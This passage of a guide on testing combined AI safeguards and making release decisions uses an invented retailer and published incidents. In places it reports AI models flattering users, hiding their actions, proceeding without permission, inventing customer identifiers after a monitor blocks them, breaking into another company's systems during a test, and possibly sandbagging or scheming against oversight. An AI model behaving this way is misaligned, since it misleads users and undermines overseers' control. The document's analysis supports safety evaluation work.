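Suppose the model team finds that the model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the safeguards team finds that the filter misses 5%. (The figures in this calculation are invented.) A harmful reply reaches the customer only if both safeguards fail:

harmful output = share the model complies with × share of those that the filter misses

If the failures are independent, the filter misses 5% of the requests that the model complies with, and the result is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%. If the filter misses 40% of them, the result is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%, eight times as much. The safeguards team's own figure doesn't reveal the difference, as the counts for 1,000 harmful requests show:

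| | Filter catches | Filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Model refuses | 938 | 42 | 980 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The filter still misses 50 of the 1,000 requests, or 5%. From the two teams' figures alone, the retailer can conclude only that the rate of harmful output is between zero and 2%. Shared failures make the system less safe here, whereas they raised the pass rate on ordinary refund requests, where a request failed if any part failed.

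Safeguards are likely to fail on some of the same inputs. A convincing false story may work on both the model and the filter, and both may perform poorly in a language that was rare in their training data. If the filter is a version of the base model, it probably has some of the same weaknesses.

The table also shows how the safeguards team could meet a target without making anyone safer. If a new filter catches ten of the 42 missed requests that the model refuses anyway, the team's miss rate falls from 5% to 4%, but eight harmful replies still get through.

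Wrong refusals add up like those ordinary failures, because a single refusal is enough to turn a customer away. If two safeguards each wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate requests, the assistant refuses between 3% and 6% of them, depending on how much the errors overlap, or 5.9% if the errors are independent. Each team would meet a 3% limit regardless of the overlap. To guarantee a total of no more than 3%, the retailer would have to hold each safeguard to 1.5% or set a limit for the two together.

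These goals can conflict. A second safeguard is most useful if it judges differently from the first, because it can catch what the first misses. But it will probably also refuse honest customers the first would have accepted.

A safeguard can also change what the model does next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. A monitor blocked up to 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, they often tried another unsafe action, such as inventing a customer identifier. The survey gives this finding its lowest certainty rating because the experiment used two fairly small open models and nobody has repeated it exactly.

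A system can block forbidden actions without completing fewer tasks. Agent-C, another system in the survey, replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Contracts between components

If every combination needed its own test, dividing the work among teams would save little. Computer scientists have an older answer called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has a contract. The contract describes what the component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. With A for an assumption and G for a guarantee, the argument for two components runs as follows:

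1. If A₁ holds, component 1 delivers G₁.
2. If A₂ holds, component 2 delivers G₂.
3. G₁ implies A₂.
4. Therefore, if A₁ holds, the two components together deliver G₂.

Each team can check its own component, which covers the first two lines. The third line requires someone to compare the contracts, but not to run the components together. If each component assumes what the other guarantees, the engineers also have to show that both guarantees hold at the start and that no later step breaks them.

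Contracts could make the retailer's two tools safe to combine (the example is again invented):

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The identity check is correct | Both tools receive the verified customer's number, and the model sees nothing from other customers' conversations |
| Record reader | The customer number is the verified one | It returns only that customer's records |
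| Email tool | The customer number is the verified one, and the address on the account is the customer's own | It sends only to that address |

The harness guarantees what both tools assume about the customer number, so any records the assistant emails go to the customer they describe. The table has no row for the language model because the result doesn't depend on its behaviour. The model can't choose the address, whatever it writes. The guarantees depend on ordinary code, which engineers can check far more thoroughly than a model's judgement.

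This doesn't contradict Spera's theorem, because the teams no longer rely on separate approval alone: someone has compared the contracts, and the email tool has a narrower capability than the one in the proof. Contracts protect only against results that somebody has thought to rule out, so these would not stop the assistant from emailing a customer an insulting message.

Contracts are harder to write for components that fail at some rate. "The filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests" is a guarantee only for the kind of requests in the safeguards team's suite, and the contract should also state whether the filter sees retrieved passages. Even then, combining this guarantee with the model's 2% ensures only that harmful output stays at or below 2%. To promise 0.1%, the safeguards team would have to guarantee that the filter misses at most 5% of the requests that the model complies with.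 The team can't check that without the model, and would have to check again after every model update.

Dantas and colleagues found some progress towards separate checking for agents. Two systems in their survey, AgentVerify and AgentProof, divide the safety requirements by subject, such as how an agent may call tools or when a person must approve an action. They check each group separately and then combine the results. Engineers can then change one group of requirements without rechecking the rest, and specialists can review the part they understand. AgentProof checked 18 workflows and found that 55% broke a rule about human approval. It can check a workflow of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second, but only if the developers have fixed the steps in advance. The refund assistant doesn't meet this condition because it decides on many of its steps during the conversation.

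The survey compares the coverage of seven systems that check or enforce safety requirements. Most cover the order of actions and the safe use of tools. None fully covers credentials (whether an identifier the agent supplies is genuine), and only Agent-C covers them in part. The agents on τ-bench showed this weakness when they invented identifiers. Interaction among several agents is almost as neglected, and AgentProof covers it only in part. The survey lists contracts between language-model agents as an open problem, because the same agent can respond differently to the same input.

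Writing precise requirements is also difficult. In one test of translating task descriptions into a formal planning language, GPT-4o's output was grammatical in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but a contract with a subtle mistake can pass every check and still permit the harm.

The survey rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as very low in certainty, usually because only one study supports the claim. In a later check, three of the researchers found 11 eligible studies that the survey had missed. The retailer could use contracts for its tools now, but it would still have to test the parts whose behaviour depends on a language model.

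### A test procedure for combined permissions

The retailer can test the assembled assistant in four steps:

1. List the risky combinations of permissions.
2. Test the whole assistant with its safeguards configured as in use.
3. Measure joint failures.
4. Repeat the test when permissions change.

**Listing combinations** starts from the harms in the company's hazard analysis. For each harm, the teams look for the smallest sets of permissions that make it possible. Spera proves that a system is unsafe exactly when its permissions include one of these sets, so the teams don't need to list larger sets that contain one. Twelve permissions form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, most of which the teams concerned could dismiss in an afternoon. The table gives three invented examples that they might keep.

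| Permissions together | Forbidden result | Change that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Read records; email any address | Customer data reaches an outsider | Send only to the address on the account |
| Read records; email the account's address; change that address | Customer data reaches an outsider | Send no records until the customer has confirmed the new address from the old one |
| Pay up to €100 without a clerk; split a claim into parts | A large refund goes out without a clerk's approval | Apply the €100 limit to the whole order |

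The second row shows how a new permission can undo an earlier repair. The email tool's contract assumed that the address on the account was the customer's own. If an accounts team later lets the assistant edit addresses, a misunderstanding in a conversation could lead it to enter someone else's. The harm requires all three permissions.

If the company can remove a combination by restricting what a tool can do, it should do that first, because a restriction in code is more reliable than a model's good behaviour. It should then write test cases for the remaining combinations.

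**Testing the whole assistant** means using the live harness, with the same thresholds and component order, and giving the filter exactly the text it receives in use. The tools should act on copies of the records and payment database, and the email tool should deliver only to a test mailbox. Each case has to give the assistant a reason to use all the permissions in the combination; otherwise a dangerous interaction can stay hidden, as it did in 12 of Zhang and colleagues' 43 cases. The cases should include ordinary requests as well as dishonest ones, since none of the failures in that study required an attacker, and should continue after a safeguard blocks something, to show what the assistant does next.

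**Measuring joint failures** takes two runs. In the first, the safeguards block requests as usual, and the testers count how many harmful results get through and how many legitimate requests the assistant refuses. The share of tasks the assistant completes correctly and safely is a useful third figure, because an assistant that refuses everything would score zero on it.

In the second run, the safeguards record their verdicts without blocking anything. When the filter stops a request in the first run, the model never sees it, so the teams can't tell whether the model would have complied. The second run fills in all four cells of the table of misses, which shows how often the components fail on the same requests. The teams should still take the rate of harmful output from the first run, because a conversation may develop differently once a safeguard has blocked something.

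Joint failures are rare, so the test suite has to be large. If the testers see no harmful output in n harmful requests, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 requests with no failures. Overlap is also hard to measure precisely. In the example, the 40% comes from only 20 requests that the model complied with, so the true figure could be from about 19% to 64%. The testers can improve the estimate by collecting more requests that the model complies with and running the filter on those.

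**To repeat the test** after adding a thirteenth permission, the teams need to review only the 12 new pairs and 66 new groups of three. They should also review combinations when a permission is widened, for example when the email tool begins to accept attachments. Removing a permission creates no new risky combination, but the retailer should repeat the test after removing or reconfiguring a safeguard, or after changing the order of components or the text that a filter receives. Any team can make such a change without realising that it affects the others, so the harness could block a new or wider permission until the product team has recorded a review of its combinations.

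## Deciding on a release from several teams' results

When every suite has run, the results rarely all point the same way. Somebody has to decide whether gains on some of them justify a loss on another. Suppose the model team at the invented retailer offers two candidates to replace the base model that the refund and coding assistants share. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the assistants carry out, and the retailer has set a limit of 1.0% on it. (All figures in this example are invented.)

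| Result | Current model | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests handled correctly | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Coding tasks completed | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Legitimate requests wrongly refused | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful compliance | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

### Three release rules

The retailer could release any candidate with a higher average score than the current model. To make a higher number always mean a better result, count the legitimate requests that the assistants don't refuse and the harmful requests that they don't carry out:

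current model: (80 + 70 + 97 + 99.5) ÷ 4 = 86.6

candidate A: (83 + 72 + 98 + 99.1) ÷ 4 = 88.0

candidate B: (83 + 72 + 98 + 98.6) ÷ 4 = 87.9

Both candidates pass. Harmful compliance could rise to almost 6.5% and the gains elsewhere would still offset it. If the retailer gave harmful compliance ten times the weight of the other results, A would pass and B would fail. But a weighted average still lets better results elsewhere offset more harm. With that weight, handling ten more refund requests in every 100 would offset carrying out one more harmful request in every 100.

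Under a veto, a candidate fails if any suite's result gets worse. Both candidates increase harmful compliance, so the retailer would release neither. A veto prevents a slow decline over many releases, but here it also keeps a better assistant from honest customers. It also raises even more false alarms than significance tests on many suites. If a candidate is exactly as good as the current model, and each of four independent results is equally likely to come out slightly higher or slightly lower, the candidate has only a 1 in 16 chance of passing.

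With fixed limits, the retailer rejects any candidate that breaks a limit, then checks whether the remaining candidates improve the system goal, which here is the success rate of both assistants. Only A passes. This rule suits the retailer best because no gain in refunds can make up for a broken limit, and small losses within the limits don't stop useful work.

The rule also has a weakness, because it does nothing to discourage candidates like A, which uses up four fifths of the margin between the current rate and the limit. The retailer should therefore ask the model team to explain any rise in harmful compliance, even one within the limit. It should also apply the limit to each assistant separately, since a combined rate of 0.9% could hide a rate of 1.5% for refunds.

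### Who sets the limits

A limit of 1.0% reflects how much harm the retailer will accept, so testing can't determine it. The limit is easier to discuss as a count. If the two assistants receive 5,000 harmful requests a month, the limit allows them to carry out 50. The current model carries out 25, while A would carry out 45 and B 70. The payment-fraud department can estimate what 50 such cases would cost, and the legal department can identify kinds of harm that need their own, much lower limits.

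The model team shouldn't set the limit, because a looser limit makes the team's own releases easier. Managers should approve the limit before anyone has seen the results. If they later decide that 1.0% was too strict, the new limit should apply from the next candidate onwards.

OpenAI's rules for models that could cause severe harm are one published example of this division. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" in an area such as cybersecurity needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it is deployed, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

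Unlike the retailer's limit, these thresholds determine when the company needs safeguards, and someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. The leaders who can overrule the advisory group also have commercial reasons to release a model, so the soundness of their decisions depends heavily on how closely the board committee watches them.

### Results close to a limit

So far the example has treated the measured rates as exact. If the retailer tested each candidate on 1,000 harmful requests, A carried out 9 and B 14. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.4% to 1.7% for A and 0.8% to 2.3% for B, so either candidate's true rate could be above or below the limit.

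The company has to decide in advance whether this uncertainty counts for or against release. If it compares only the measured rate with the limit, it will sometimes release a model that exceeds the limit. It can instead require 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1.0%. Candidate A would then need about 24,000 test requests, assuming its measured rate stayed at 0.9%. The requests would also have to be truly different from one another, because thousands of variations on 50 stories provide much less information.

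With only 1,000 requests, the retailer could allow a candidate at most four failures and keep the same confidence. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, like the current one, would fail that test more than half the time. With a small suite, the retailer must therefore either let some bad models through or reject many good ones.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose the retailer decides using only the measured rate, and a candidate's true failure rate is 1.4%. The candidate has about a 17% chance of meeting the limit by failing on ten or fewer of 1,000 new requests. If the model team submits five such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. The people who decide on a release should therefore know how many earlier candidates failed.

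Noise in the success rates matters less here, because a mistake would usually mean that the retailer misses a small improvement. The retailer can use the ordinary sample sizes for comparing two versions and accept some uncertainty.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

These rules help little if no suite measures what goes wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

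OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for launch. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among others. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic, which would be an interaction effect.

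One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

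The combined model generally looked good in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test cases. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a release.

No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. In hands-on testing, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and others were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy.

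OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It launched the model and later described this as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat deception, invented facts, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give hands-on testing more weight, offer some users an optional early trial, and list known limitations in release notes.

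None of the three release rules would have reliably stopped this update. A veto might have stopped it by chance, if one offline result had fallen for a reason unrelated to sycophancy. A limit on sycophancy would have worked only if OpenAI could already measure it. The testers' unease was the best warning available, and a rule based only on scores would have excluded it.

OpenAI later held back a model because of its behaviour. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a September 2026 Wall Street Journal interview with the company's head of safety systems. She said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision fits the 2025 promise, but one cancelled release doesn't show how consistently OpenAI keeps it.

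### Anthropic's Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the products around the model. The API that other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's models was unaffected.

| Change | Purpose | Introduced | Ended |
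|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | Cheaper, faster resumption of a session | 26 March | 10 April |
| System prompt line that limited the length of replies | Less wordy output | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic deliberately traded some intelligence for speed when it changed the default reasoning effort. Some users had waited so long for an answer that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default, and many complained. Anthropic then reversed the change because users preferred better answers.

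The program that deleted old reasoning had a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. After an hour without activity, the program was supposed to delete most of this record once. Instead, it did so on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers reach their usage limits faster, because the system could no longer reuse stored text.

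This fault occurred where Claude Code's context management, the interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning met. It got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

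The prompt line told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no regression in the chosen suites. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this result, and the worst of many results can be partly due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the drop.

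The timing also made the investigation harder, because each change affected different users on a different schedule and together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests and internal use did not reproduce the problems.

Anthropic announced several remedies:

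- More employees will use exactly the version that customers use.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will continue to test the effect of individual lines.
- Prompt changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period, more tests and a gradual release.
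- The company will improve its automated code review. When Opus 4.7 received all the relevant code, it found the deletion bug, which Opus 4.6 did not.

A veto rule would have stopped the reduction in reasoning effort, because Anthropic had measured a small loss in advance. Fixed limits would have allowed it if the loss was within them. The prompt line would have passed under any release rule that used the chosen test suites, so only a broader selection of tests could have stopped it before release.

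### Divided teams as a possible cause

OpenAI reports that it tested changes separately and that some relevant research was not part of the launch process, but it does not say that separate teams made the changes. Anthropic describes a bug in how several parts of its system interacted, but does not name the teams responsible for those parts. Neither company blames divided team ownership, and a single team could have made the same mistakes.

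It is still reasonable to infer that such failures are harder to prevent when several teams share the work and nobody is responsible for testing the combined product. But we can't tell from the two accounts how much this matters, because both come from companies explaining their own failures, and successful releases rarely get such detailed reports.

### Safety cases

A table of scores doesn't show why a release that passes a set of test suites should be safe. Engineers in other industries use a safety case to make that argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It should also list the known doubts that could defeat a claim.

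For candidate A, the main claim could be that the refund assistant, as configured for release, carries out no more than 1.0% of harmful requests. The invented safety case needs evidence from several teams:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Supplied by | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble real attempts | Comparison with last year's fraud reports | Payment-fraud department | Fraudsters may have new stories |
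| The assistant stays below the limit on those requests | 25,000 requests through the whole assistant | Product team | Few tests last longer than ten turns |
| The filter receives the same text in tests and in use | Comparison of test and live records | Safeguards team | The product team edits the harness every week |
| The assistant can't email records to outsiders | Review of the email tool's code | Communications team | A planned feature will let customers change their address |

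The main claim depends on all four supporting claims. Even a perfect result on 25,000 requests is poor evidence if the filter receives different text in live use than in testing. A list of scores would not require anyone to check for that difference.

The teams also have to agree on which parts of the world the argument covers. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, explains that assurance starts by drawing a boundary around the system. A boundary that is too narrow leaves nobody responsible for some risks, while one that is too wide makes the designers answer for things they can't control. The retailer should include its refund policy, which its own staff write, but can treat the customer's bank as part of the surroundings. Long adds that the work should run from the start of development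 until the company retires the system.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation before they continue reinforcement learning on their most capable models. In July, its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

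The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the technical measures into three areas:

- Alignment training aims to make the model act as its developers intend. Developers should check training data by hand as well as automatically, and graders should penalise attempts to cheat the test. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide that reasoning from monitors.
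- Containment aims to keep the model inside its test environment. Developers should let versions of the model from the training run attack that environment, then repair the weaknesses they find.
- Monitoring aims to detect harmful actions quickly. Live monitors should alert a person on call and pause a run before it causes harm, and records of the agents' actions should be impossible to alter later.

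Under the proposal described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

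These vetoes, unlike the veto rule for scores, let a manager object to a weak argument even if every result has improved. thezvi welcomes them but would extend them to board members and technical staff, since senior managers may share the same view. He also doubts that the full list of measures would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

The guidelines cover training but not deployment, so they don't directly answer the retailer's question. OpenAI has since extended the idea of staged approval. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before it moves to public use.

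Outsiders will examine part of this work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements in the same month with four organisations to assess alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months and plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi considers the access narrower than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

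### An external review of a Google DeepMind safety case

One published review of a safety case shows what outsiders can find. In the safety case, published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it was as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans and had a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

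In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined both steps. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately and noted concerns, then analysed possible routes to harm and looked for counterexamples.

Several of the reviewers' concerns would matter for any product with many parts. They could not tell whether the "AI model" in the argument meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and protective filters. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a small research group or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The published case did not define severe harm, and the reviewers could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on a release.

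They also challenged the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither incident required anyone to hide anything, and both show that a single approved change can get past ordinary controls and do great damage. Because both were accidents, they don't show how easily a model could carry out a deliberate plan.

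The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about how Gemini behaved on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. The tests covered a limited range of situations, and the case did not rule out that the model had deliberately performed below its ability.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, although it may have been only exploratory research. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and looked for reasons to reject the case. They also praised its unusually clear structure and attributed its gaps to the state of the field, not to one company.

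### Can a tidy argument hide weak evidence?

These findings support a common objection to safety cases, which is that a diagram with a claim at the top and test results underneath can look convincing even if the results barely support the claim. The people who write the argument usually want the release to go ahead, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for doubts. Long makes the deeper objection that it isn't clear how to apply established safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether it works there, because anyone who tries quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems.

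Defenders can reply that the structure makes weak evidence easier to find. Barrett and colleagues could identify the unsupported step about human oversight because Google DeepMind had written it down. If the company had published only a table of test scores, outsiders would have had to guess why it considered those scores sufficient.

The reply is convincing only if someone independent checks the argument and can stop or change the release. One round of the review took about four person-months, which is far too slow for a prompt that changes several times a week. The retailer could write a full safety case only for new base models and new permissions, and update just the affected claims after smaller changes. It should also ask someone outside the responsible teams to argue against the release.

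### The release record

Whatever rule the retailer uses, it should write down what it decided and on what basis. The record can be one page long. This one, for candidate A, is invented:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact versions tested | Base model A3, filter 9.2, harness 212, system prompt 31, search index of 5 October |
| Results against limits | Harmful compliance 0.9% in 25,000 requests, limit 1.0%; refunds 83%, coding 72% |
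| Earlier candidates | One, candidate B, rejected at 1.4% |
| Suites not run | Slow payment server, because the test server was out of order |
| Dissent | Two clerks find the replies to upset customers cold; the safeguards team wants more long conversations |
| Person deciding | The head of customer operations, by name, with the date and reasons |
| Conditions for reversal | More than 20 confirmed harmful actions in a week, or any payment above €100 without a clerk's approval |

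The results apply only to the combination of versions that the teams tested. Anthropic's employees often used a build meant for testing new features, and the company now wants more of them to use the public build. If the product team changes the system prompt after the tests, the record will show that customers have a different version from the one tested.

An entry listing the test suites that were not run prevents managers from mistaking a missing result for a good one. The entry should also list known risks that no suite tests. At OpenAI in April 2025, it could have included sycophancy, which staff had already discussed.

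People who object to the release should write their own entries, because the team that wants the release may soften their objections when summarizing them. The person deciding can overrule an objection but should answer it. If the clerks say the model's replies sound cold, the head of customer operations could read 50 conversations before deciding, or release the model to a few customers and ask them what they think.

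One named person should make the final decision, even if several others can veto it, for the same reason that each suite has a single owner. The record also lets the company check later whether that person had the relevant information, which is fairer than judging the decision by its outcome alone.

The conditions for reversing the release should use numbers that the company can observe afterwards. At a rate of 0.9% and 5,000 harmful requests a month, the retailer should expect about ten harmful actions a week, so more than 20 would be a strong sign that something had changed. The record should also name who can switch back without asking permission. OpenAI recognised its problem on a Sunday, and the retailer's on-call engineer should be able to act on a weekend without waiting for Monday's meeting.
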